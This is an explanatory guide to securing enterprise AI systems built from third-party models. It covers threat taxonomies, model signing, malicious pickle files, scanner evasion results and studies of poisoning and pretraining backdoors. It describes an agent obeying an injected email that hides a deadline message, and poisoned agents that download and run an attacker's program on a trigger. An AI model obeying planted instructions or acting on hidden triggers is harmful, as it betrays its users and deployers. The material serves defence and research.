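# Securing enterprise AI systems built from third-party models, and the market for AI security tools

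## What an enterprise AI system is made of and where it can be attacked

An enterprise AI system is software that a company builds around one or more machine-learning models, for instance to answer customers, sort documents or write code. Few companies train such models from scratch. Most download some, rent others, and connect them to their own records with software from other suppliers. With generative AI (models that produce text or images), different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. A company securing its system is therefore responsible for parts that it did not make and often cannot inspect.

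Much of the work of securing an enterprise AI system is familiar, such as patching servers, protecting passwords and vetting suppliers. But models also have some weaknesses that older methods do not cover well. An attacker may have tampered with the data from which a model learned, so that it misbehaves later. Attackers may also plant instructions in the text that a model reads while it works, and the model may carry them out.

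### The parts, from training data to tools

Every language model begins with training data, much of it copied from public websites. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the text well. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. No developer can check that much text by hand, and outsiders control most of the sites it comes from. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a listed domain can change what later downloads contain.

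When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. If the developer releases the file, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Many companies train such a model further on their own data, a step known as fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model inherits whatever the original contained, including its flaws. Fine-tuning can change all the weights or produce an adapter, a small add-on file that alters the original model's behaviour. Developers share models, adapters and datasets on model hubs, public sites such as Hugging Face.

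Alternatively, the developer keeps the weights and rents out access. The customer sends text over the internet and gets an answer back. Companies that use several models often route their requests through an AI gateway, software that directs each request to the right model and often stores the access keys for all of them.

The remaining parts connect the model to the company's business. A retrieval store is a collection of documents. When a question comes in, software searches the store and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. An agent is a model that takes actions by calling software tools, often over many steps. At each step, it requests an action, receives the result as more text, and decides what to do next. Tool servers are the programs that provide the agent with these actions or with data, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard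 for connecting models to tools.

### An insurer as an example

A fictional insurer uses AI in four places. Its staff ask questions about policies to a rented frontier model, one of the most capable on the market. They reach it through a gateway, and it draws on a retrieval store of policy documents. The insurer has also fine-tuned an open-weight model on past claims to draft assessments for claims handlers. A small classifier from a model hub sorts incoming documents into types, such as invoices and medical reports. An email agent that runs on the rented model reads customers' messages, looks up their files and sends replies.

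| Part | Who made it | What an attacker could gain there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of the large models | Model providers, largely from public websites | Hidden behaviour in every model that learns from the data |
| Past claims, used for fine-tuning | The insurer, from text that customers and repairers wrote | Claim assessments that favour the attacker |
| Open-weight base model | A model provider, by way of a hub | Hidden behaviour that carries over into the claims model |
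| Fine-tuned claims model | The insurer | Customer details that the model memorised in training |
| Document classifier | An independent developer, by way of a hub | Misfiled documents, or control of the computer that opens an unsafe model file |
| Rented frontier model | A model provider | Influence over the answers that staff and the email agent receive |
| AI gateway | An open-source project; the insurer runs it | Access keys, and a copy of every question and answer |
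| Retrieval store | The insurer, from its own and outside documents | False answers, or planted instructions that resurface with each matching search |
| Email agent | The insurer, on top of the rented model | Customer files, and messages sent in the insurer's name |
| Tool servers for mail and customer files | An outside developer (mail) and the insurer (files) | Copies of correspondence, and a way to steer the agent |

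Some of these parts are much easier for an attacker to reach than others. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities: control over some of the training data, control over the model, control over resources the model reads at run time, and query access, meaning the ability to put questions to the model. An attacker can put text in front of the email agent by sending one email, but tampering with a popular open-weight model takes skill and some luck, since the insurer has to choose that model.

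### What sets these systems apart from ordinary software

The insurer cannot rely on ordinary software security alone, for two reasons. The first is that nobody can determine a model's learned behaviour by reading its weights. A programmer who distrusts a conventional program can search its source code for the line that copies data to a stranger, but a model has no such line because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. Testing shows only how the model responds to the inputs tested, so a model that misbehaves only after one unusual phrase can pass every test that omits the phrase.

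Vassilev and colleagues accept that conventional scans of model files catch some problems, but conclude that detecting a tampered model requires new methods. They also recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm a malicious output can do. Provenance, the verifiable record of who made a model and from what, is valuable because a company that cannot inspect a model's behaviour directly can still find out where the model came from.

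The second property applies to language models in particular, which receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. When a customer writes to the insurer, the email agent's model receives one long sequence containing the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, passages from the customer's file and the results of earlier actions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Database programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent. Developers can put tags around untrusted text and train a model to give it less authority, but this only makes the model tend to ignore planted instructions, and an attacker can look for the exceptions.

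The insurer's classifier does not have this second weakness. It only returns a label, so an email cannot make it forward a file. An attacker can still alter a document so that the classifier mislabels it, an attack called evasion.

### Poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection and jailbreaks

Poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves, often long before the victim has chosen a model. NIST's taxonomy uses "model poisoning" for the related case where an attacker builds a malicious model and offers it to others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four further routes that fine-tuning opens: adding bad examples to the fine-tuning data, editing the weights directly, publishing a tampered adapter, and uploading harmful data to a provider's fine-tuning service. Bad examples are a particular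 concern for the insurer because outsiders wrote much of the text in its claims.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Poisoning is one way to create it. The insurer's claims model might assess most claims sensibly but recommend full payment whenever a claim names a certain repair garage. A trigger can be an odd string of characters, but Li and colleagues also describe triggers that consist of long text templates, topics, or cues that carry over from one language to another. The insurer bears the loss here, but if the backdoor came with the base model, every other company that built on it could suffer losses too.

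Poisoning can also make a model worse overall, or shift its answers on one topic, without leaving a backdoor. A model can become less safe even with no attacker involved. In tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples weakened the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

Prompt injection happens later, while the system is running, and leaves the weights unchanged. The attacker uses text to make the model follow their instructions, either directly, by typing it into the system, or indirectly, by placing it in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the insurer's case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. One message, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark a critical deadline email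 as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent complies, and the summary looks normal to the user. All 13 models in the paper's public contest were vulnerable to indirect injection.

The victim of an indirect injection is often the person the agent is working for, who may never learn of the attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that makes a model break its provider's rules, for instance to obtain instructions for something dangerous. The harm falls mainly on third parties and on the reputation of whoever offered the model. Most people who type into the insurer's systems are its own employees, so jailbreaks are probably a smaller concern for it than indirect injection. A company with a public chatbot might reasonably be more concerned about jailbreaks.

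### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

All of these attacks target AI systems. Press coverage and sales material often confuse them with the use of AI to attack or defend other systems. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a year of investigations by the model provider Anthropic into attackers who used AI in their operations. The systems targeted in such operations may contain no AI. An attacker may also need only a well-worded message, and no AI, to hijack the insurer's email agent. The distinction matters to a buyer because a product that uses AI to spot intruders on a network does not necessarily protect a model from planted instructions.

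### The threat lists that practitioners use

Security teams rarely draw up their list of threats from nothing. They start from public ones, and three organisations maintain those in widest use.

NIST's taxonomy is the most useful for definitions. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include disrupting a service, corrupting its output, extracting private information and enabling misuse. NIST plans to update it every year, but the March 2025 edition was still current in early December 2026.

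ATLAS, a catalogue by the US research non-profit MITRE, describes what attackers do in much finer detail. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Version 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. EC-Council, a body that certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques for achieving them. The catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases, more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and wider coverage of agents. Some entries cover attacks that use AI rather than target it, such as phishing with faked voices and video, so a team protecting its own models has to filter them out.

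Each technique in ATLAS also has a maturity label: Feasible, Demonstrated or, if attackers have used it in practice, Realized. MITRE rates supply-chain compromise through models as Realized, but that entry covers ordinary malware inside a model file as well as poisoned models. Poisoning a model's weights has a separate entry, which is rated only Demonstrated, as is indirect prompt injection. Malicious agent tools are rated Realized, and MITRE cites a tool server that stole users' private data.

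The third organisation is OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its ranking of security flaws in web applications. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for applications of large language models on August 3, 2026. The entries, in the order that SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives, are:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
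3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks the service)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of system prompts and similar instructions)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search technology behind retrieval stores)
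10. Improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checks)

This order is based more on professional opinion than on recorded incidents. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and incident data for about 25%. The data came from 7,714 incidents, of which OWASP could classify 6,639. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP explains that teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach public databases. This may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had seldom tried, and the incident data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

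Expert opinion and the evidence match better for the next two entries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they match closely for sensitive information disclosure. In an announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity names excessive agency, up from sixth place to third, as the risk on which experts and the record agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for agents, and other vendors sponsor the project or contribute to the list. Buyers should know that some of the people who help rank the risks also sell protection against them, although this does not make the ranking wrong.

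OWASP keeps a separate list of risks for agents. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates the list to December 9, 2025, although the list has 2026 in its title. The first three risks, as numbered in Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. The insurer might also find the list in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, part of a governance framework from an open-source foundation for the finance industry. Other entries there include supply-chain vulnerabilities, poisoned memory, and exploitation of people's trust in agents.

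The lists define some terms differently. NIST uses "jailbreak" only for attacks through prompts, while MITRE also includes changes to a model's weights that remove its safety behaviour. OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes input from legitimate users that alters a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. "Poisoning" often covers false documents in a retrieval store, even though no training takes place and deleting the document may be enough to end the attack. When a security vendor promises the insurer protection against poisoning, the insurer should ask whether the product examines the model's weights, the training data or the documents in the store.

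## Checking a third-party model before loading it

The insurer's document classifier could do damage before it sorts a single document. Some model files run code on the computer that opens them, so a check that comes after loading may come too late. A company therefore needs an intake procedure, a set of checks that every downloaded model goes through before anyone uses it:

1. Record the model, including its publisher, exact version, files and intended use.
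2. Confirm its origin, meaning that the files really come from the publisher named on the page.
3. Inspect the files for anything that could run code.
4. Load the model in isolation, on a machine that holds no passwords or customer data and has no internet connection.
5. Approve one fixed version, and let working systems load only that version.

These steps protect the company's computers and establish where a model came from, but detecting a backdoor in the weights requires different tests.

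### Recording the model

The record should let the insurer find out months later which of its systems use this file. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, serves this purpose. CycloneDX, an OWASP standard for such lists, has a format for machine learning. A useful entry for a model gives its address on the hub, version, base model and licence, and lists the systems that depend on it.

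Much of this information comes from the model card, a description written by the publisher. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in it. A bill of materials that copies the card is no more reliable than the card, so the insurer should note which entries it has checked itself.

Researchers are working on records that outsiders can verify. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, a short value that fixes the dataset without revealing it. A developer could later prove that a certain document was or was not in the set. Proving that a model was trained on that data is harder, and no existing method is practical for large models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes enforcing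 verifiable claims about how developers trained and released a model. For now, companies must still trust the publisher for most entries in an AI bill of materials.

### Confirming the publisher

A familiar name on a model hub is weak evidence of where a model came from. Attackers on Hugging Face have imitated the names of reputable organisations and well-known models. Meiklejohn and colleagues also cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site. Someone with such a token could upload a malicious model to the real publisher's account.

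Abandoned account names are another problem. Hubs identify a model by the publisher's account name followed by the model's name, and programs use this address to download it. If a publisher deletes or renames its account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can put a different model at the old address. Any program that still uses the address will download the new owner's model. The insurer can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the model, or by requesting a specific version by its commit hash, an identifier computed from the version's contents. If that version no longer exists at the address, the download fails.

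A digital signature provides much better evidence. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hashes and confirm that the files are the ones the publisher signed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover the weights, configuration files and datasets.

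Publishers can lose private keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by using keys that last only minutes. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and receives a short-lived certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity. After signing, the publisher no longer needs the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that only allows additions, so publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make.

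Hashing and signing take little computing time for most models. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30-gigabyte Llama 3.1 8B in about 1.5 seconds. The largest model they tried, at nearly 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Hashing, which the recipient has to repeat, took nearly all of that time.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular identity signed exactly these files. The recipient must also know which identity to expect, because an impostor can sign a malicious model under their own name. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the expected identity, and IBM gives the email address that should appear in the signatures on its models. A signature does not show how the publisher trained the model or how the model behaves.

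Buyers should check how much of the release a signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on releases in which the publisher signed only some files, such as the weights. The attacker changes the unsigned templates and metadata, and the signature stays valid. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) covers a related problem with compressed copies. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes the files, so the original signature no longer matches. A company that quantizes a model can sign the result itself.

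Model signatures are still uncommon. Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the hub's own signing option, according to research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, while IBM labels its signatures experimental. OpenSSF describes a Google prototype that automatically signs models when publishers upload them to Kaggle, another hub.

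Recipients also have to check the signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking them when a model is uploaded to a hub, before it is deployed, and whenever it becomes an input to another model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking at download is still manual, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can verify a model before the software using it starts. Companies that want to introduce signing in stages can start with the maturity levels in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI.

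### How opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, uses it to store them. The format is convenient because it can save almost any Python object, but a pickle file is really a small program that rebuilds the object when someone opens it. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how this works:

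1. An application asks Python to load the file, and Python begins executing the instructions inside.
2. One instruction names a function, which Python imports.
3. Other instructions supply the function's inputs.
4. A further instruction calls the function with those inputs.
5. Python adds the result to the object it is rebuilding and moves on to the next instruction.

A pickle file can name functions for Python to call when the file is loaded. In a legitimate model, such a function might read a block of weights into memory, but the file can name nearly any function available to Python, including one that runs operating-system commands. Those commands run with the permissions of whoever opened the file, before the model has processed any input. The model may then work normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have collected details about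 the victim's computer, stolen credentials and opened reverse shells, connections that let an outsider control the machine.

Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, yet the format remains common. Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 45% of them contained pickle files, and these repositories were together downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month. About 21% offered their models only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

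### What safetensors removes and what it leaves open

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file stores the weights and the information needed to arrange them. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so opening a file only reads data. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure. The insurer should choose it whenever a publisher offers it.

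A repository with a safetensors file can still be dangerous. Publishers often keep a pickle copy for older software, and an application may load that copy unless its settings forbid it. Repositories with both formats had about 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025.

Some repositories also include custom loading code. The weights are only numbers, so other software has to perform the model's calculations. Common libraries contain the code for standard designs, but the publisher of an unusual design may supply its own Python files. Hugging Face's Transformers library can run these files if the developer turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. A company should leave this setting off unless a programmer has read the code.

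Configuration files are also worth checking, because researchers have found that malicious ones can trigger code during loading even when the model file is unaltered. Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, since the format stores harmful and harmless weights in the same way.

### Scanners, restricted loaders and PickleBall

Most model scanners read a pickle file's instructions without executing them. They extract the functions the file would call and compare them with a list.

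A denylist scanner flags functions that are on a list of forbidden ones. It works well against familiar malware but misses any dangerous function that isn't listed, and Python's many libraries contain a great number of these. An allowlist scanner flags every function that isn't on a list of permitted ones, so it is stricter but also raises alarms about harmless models that use an unlisted function. Hugging Face's scanner combines both lists and leaves the user to judge functions that appear on neither. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) warns that users who see many false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

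Other tools act while the model loads. A dynamic scanner loads it, preferably in a sealed environment, and watches for suspicious requests to the operating system. A restricted loader, such as PyTorch's weights-only loader, blocks functions outside an allowlist. The weights-only loader has been PyTorch's default since version 2.6. It is a sensible precaution, but many existing models do not work with it. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained at least one model the loader would block. Some libraries therefore turn off the weights-only loader to keep their models working.

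PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the single allowlist with a separate policy for each type of model. It analyses the source code of the library that produced the model to work out which classes and functions a model of that type needs. The policy specifies what the file may import and a smaller set of functions it may call. An image-recognition model can then use the functions its library requires without making them available to every other model. If a file imports something outside the policy, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it.

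In a test, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 benign models from 16 libraries and blocked all 84 malicious models, adding about 2.6% to the loading time. Existing scanners had already found 82 of the 84, so the test shows little about attacks that scanners miss. The researchers had to adjust some library code by hand. They also acknowledge that an attacker might misuse functions that PickleBall permits, though they knew of no such attack. PickleBall probably suits a company that relies on a few libraries better than a hub that hosts every kind of model.

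### How often malicious files get past the scanners

Liu and colleagues tested four scanners: two open-source tools, PickleScan and ModelScan, and the online services of Hugging Face and Protect AI, a startup that Palo Alto Networks has since bought. They identified 22 ways that five common AI frameworks can end up loading pickle data. All four scanners missed 19 of them, even though the researchers used an easily recognisable malicious command. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Protect AI's scanner did best but still missed 89% of these functions, while the others missed nearly all of them.

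Some of these gaps have closed. Protect AI upgraded its scanner after receiving the findings, and the Keras developers fixed one loading route. NVIDIA fixed one problem in its NeMo toolkit but postponed fixing another because the available remedy would have made the application unusable.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested five tools against newer attacks. They inserted malicious code into 3,000 models, 1,000 for each of three attack types, and ran the tools on these and on 3,000 benign models.

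| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 3,000) | Caught in the hardest attack (of 1,000) | Benign models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List-based scan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Denylist scan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist scan | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Allowlist during loading | 2,039 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Observation during loading | 2,681 | 821 | 0 |

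Fickling caught every attack, but it also flagged 94% of the benign models, so its warnings would hardly help anyone tell safe models from malicious ones. ModelTracer had the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. The weights-only loader stopped two of the attack types completely and almost never stopped the third, but that third attack is harder to carry out because the victim must first install a malicious Python package. The researchers also uploaded examples to Hugging Face, where all five of the hub's scanners missed the hardest attack and one caught the other two types.

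Both research teams designed their attacks to evade scanners, so these figures do not show how much ordinary malware gets through. A scanner is worth running because it costs little and catches known attacks. But a clean result is weak evidence of safety against a skilled attacker, and it is not a good enough reason for the insurer to open a pickle file on an important machine.

### Flagged models in public code

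Even a correct warning from a scanner has little effect if developers ignore it or never see it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026. They found the names of 3,757 models (22.1%) in at least one project, with a total of 21,313 references across 5,040 repositories.

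Developers had also used 136 of the flagged models as the base for 419 fine-tuned derivatives, and the database had flagged 43 of these too. Repositories that referred to flagged models produced 185 software packages, mostly container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face. One sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads had 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

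To see how developers used the models, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They traced where each program passed the model's name and extracted the most common patterns. None of these patterns included a check of the publisher, the file's hash or its contents. Some programs did test conditions before loading a model, but these were for matters such as whether a saved copy already existed.

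The researchers then examined loading code in the frameworks most relevant to the flagged weaknesses. The code left the weakness exposed in 553 of the 554 places where it could matter. Some programs used loading functions that had no safeguard, while others omitted an available safeguard or turned it off. In 48 places, developers explicitly allowed the repository's own code to run.

A flag means that an automated scanner found something it classifies as unsafe, which might be malicious code or just an unusual function in a harmless file. Kellas and colleagues describe a language model with more than a million downloads that Hugging Face's scanner marked as suspicious. They read through its operations and concluded that it was benign. The flagged model with the most references in the GitHub study is one that Hugging Face made for testing. The count of 16,977 therefore probably includes many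 harmless models, and it leaves out malicious ones that the scanner missed.

Code can refer to a model that the program never loads. The pattern analysis looked for common structures, so it could have missed checks that only a few projects perform.

Public code is also an imperfect guide to what companies do. GitHub hosts student exercises and abandoned experiments alongside serious products, and the study did not cover private model registries. A company might scan every model at an internal download server, in which case its application code would contain no check. But private developers could be just as careless, and Nguyen and colleagues think their counts understate the total exposure. The study gives good reason to doubt that warnings on a hub are enough to keep flagged models out of software, but it does not estimate how many enterprises use them.

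### Loading in isolation and fixing the version

Inspection can miss malicious code, so staff should first load the model where such code can do little harm, such as a temporary virtual machine with no access keys. They copy the model files in, disconnect the machine from the network, and record which processes the model starts and which files it touches. They should delete the machine afterwards. Malicious code may stay inactive when it detects a test environment, so the working system should also run the model with few permissions.

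If a publisher offers only a pickle file, staff can convert it on the temporary machine by loading it with the weights-only loader, saving the weights as safetensors and keeping only the new file. They should do this themselves, because attackers have targeted public conversion services. They should then open the new file on a second isolated machine with software that reads only safetensors, in case malicious code saved a different kind of file with a safetensors name.

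Once a model passes, the insurer must make sure its systems use the files it checked. Publishers can change a repository at any time, and a program set to download the latest version will get whatever is there. Hugging Face recommends specifying a commit hash when downloading. It is safer to copy the approved files to an internal store, record their hashes, sign them with the insurer's own key, and block working systems from downloading models directly from hubs.

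### The insurer's classifier, step by step

Suppose an employee proposes using a small classifier that an independent developer published on a hub. The repository contains the weights in both pickle and safetensors formats, a configuration file, and a requirements file that lists Python packages to install.

The security team records the repository's address, commit hash and files, and the classifier's planned use, in the AI bill of materials. According to the model card, the developer fine-tuned the classifier from a well-known open-weight model. The team marks this as the developer's claim and looks up both models in public scan databases. Neither model has a warning, so the review continues.

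**Confirming the origin.** The classifier is unsigned. The developer's website links to the hub account, which has a consistent two-year history. This makes an impostor less likely but does not rule out a stolen account, so the team treats the publisher as unverified. If the classifier were going to approve payments, an unverified publisher might be reason enough to reject it. The insurer could instead fine-tune its own classifier from a signed base model, which is affordable for a model this small.

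**Inspect the files.** The team downloads only the safetensors weights, the configuration file and the vocabulary file that the classifier needs to read text, not the pickle copy. The configuration names a standard design that the insurer's existing library supports, so the classifier needs no custom code. One package in the requirements file is unfamiliar, so the team refuses to install it and tries the classifier without it. If the classifier had needed the package, the team would have stopped until someone had reviewed it as separate software. Pradhan and colleagues found requirements files in only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, and their hardest attack depends on a victim installing a malicious package.

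**Loading in isolation.** The team loads the classifier in a temporary virtual machine, with `trust_remote_code` off and settings that accept only safetensors. The classifier starts no unexpected processes and attempts no network connections. The team runs several hundred invented invoices and medical reports through it to confirm that it classifies them correctly before using it on real customer documents.

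The team approves one version of the classifier, copies its files to the insurer's internal store, signs them and records the hashes. The approval covers only document sorting. The classifier runs without internet access and without permission to open any customer file except the document it is sorting. When the developer publishes an update, the team repeats the procedure.

### If a loaded file proves malicious

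Suppose an employee skipped the procedure and opened the pickle copy on a work laptop, and a scanner flagged it a week later. The team should immediately disconnect the laptop from the network, to cut off any reverse shell, while it checks whether the alarm is genuine. It should leave the laptop switched on to preserve evidence in its memory.

Deleting the model is not enough, because its code has already run and may have installed something else. The team should assume that the attacker copied every password and access key the laptop could reach, including keys for the hub, the cloud account and the AI gateway. The team should revoke and replace them from a different computer, then check the logs for use of the old keys since the day the file was opened.

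The team can use the bill of materials and the file's hash to find other machines that loaded the same model. It should investigate each one and rebuild any affected machine from a clean copy of its software. It should also distrust models or datasets saved on those machines after the infection, since the attacker could have altered them. If the laptop had access to medical reports, the team should tell the insurer's lawyers early, because the insurer may be legally required to notify customers or regulators. The team should also report the file to the hub so that other users can be warned.

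If the same file had run only in the temporary virtual machine, the team would just need to save the file and the logs as evidence, delete the machine, reject the model and report it.

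## Judging whether a model has been poisoned

The intake checks do not reveal backdoors in a model's weights, so a buyer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as where the training data came from and how the model behaves in tests. This evidence exposes some backdoors, but no available test can show that a model has none.

A backdoor can reach the insurer by three routes. An outsider can plant text on public websites that a model provider later copies for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Someone can add bad examples to the much smaller dataset that a company uses for fine-tuning. Or the insurer can download a base model that already contains a backdoor and build its own model on top. The insurer has a chance of noticing poison in its own fine-tuning data, which it can read, but it will never see most of the text used to train a base model.

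### How many documents a simple backdoor takes

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the pretraining data. On that assumption, large models looked fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could insert. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

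Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

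The team found the same pattern for two other behaviours. They continued training a partly trained model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Souly and colleagues tested two simple behaviours, producing gibberish and switching languages, partly because they are easy to measure during pretraining. An agent that sends customer files to a stranger has to choose the right action and write it in the right form, and the researchers leave open whether such a behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also did not give their pretrained models the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching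 backdoor slowly weakened. The study is therefore good evidence that a large dataset offers little protection by itself, but 250 poisoned documents may not be enough to create a harmful backdoor in a commercial model.

### A backdoor that survives training as an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, a successfully poisoned agent issued a command to download and run a program from the attacker's address.

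The researchers compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. A user's own request could then set off the backdoor without further action by the attacker.

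The most effective poisoned documents looked like manuals, forum answers or programmers' notes, and simply stated that the trigger called for the command. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent worked much less well. The more effective documents are also harder to spot when filtering the data.

The main results use Pass@32, which counts an attack as successful on a test prompt if at least one of the agent's 32 responses to that prompt contained the malicious command. Pass@1 is the share of individual responses that contained the command. The table gives both measures after all training, averaged over three training runs.

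| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary string, Pass@32 | Ordinary string, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Pass@32 is the more relevant measure for an attacker who can try repeatedly, for example by sending the insurer's email agent a message every day. Pass@1 better indicates the risk from a single message. The rare-string results suggest that some prompts are much more vulnerable than others. If every response had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on roughly 40% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%.

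Results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so an attacker could not have predicted how well the poison would work.

A buyer who relied only on ordinary evaluations would have had no reason to reject the poisoned models. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a separate set of 300 command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the malicious command.

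### A constant count or a percentage

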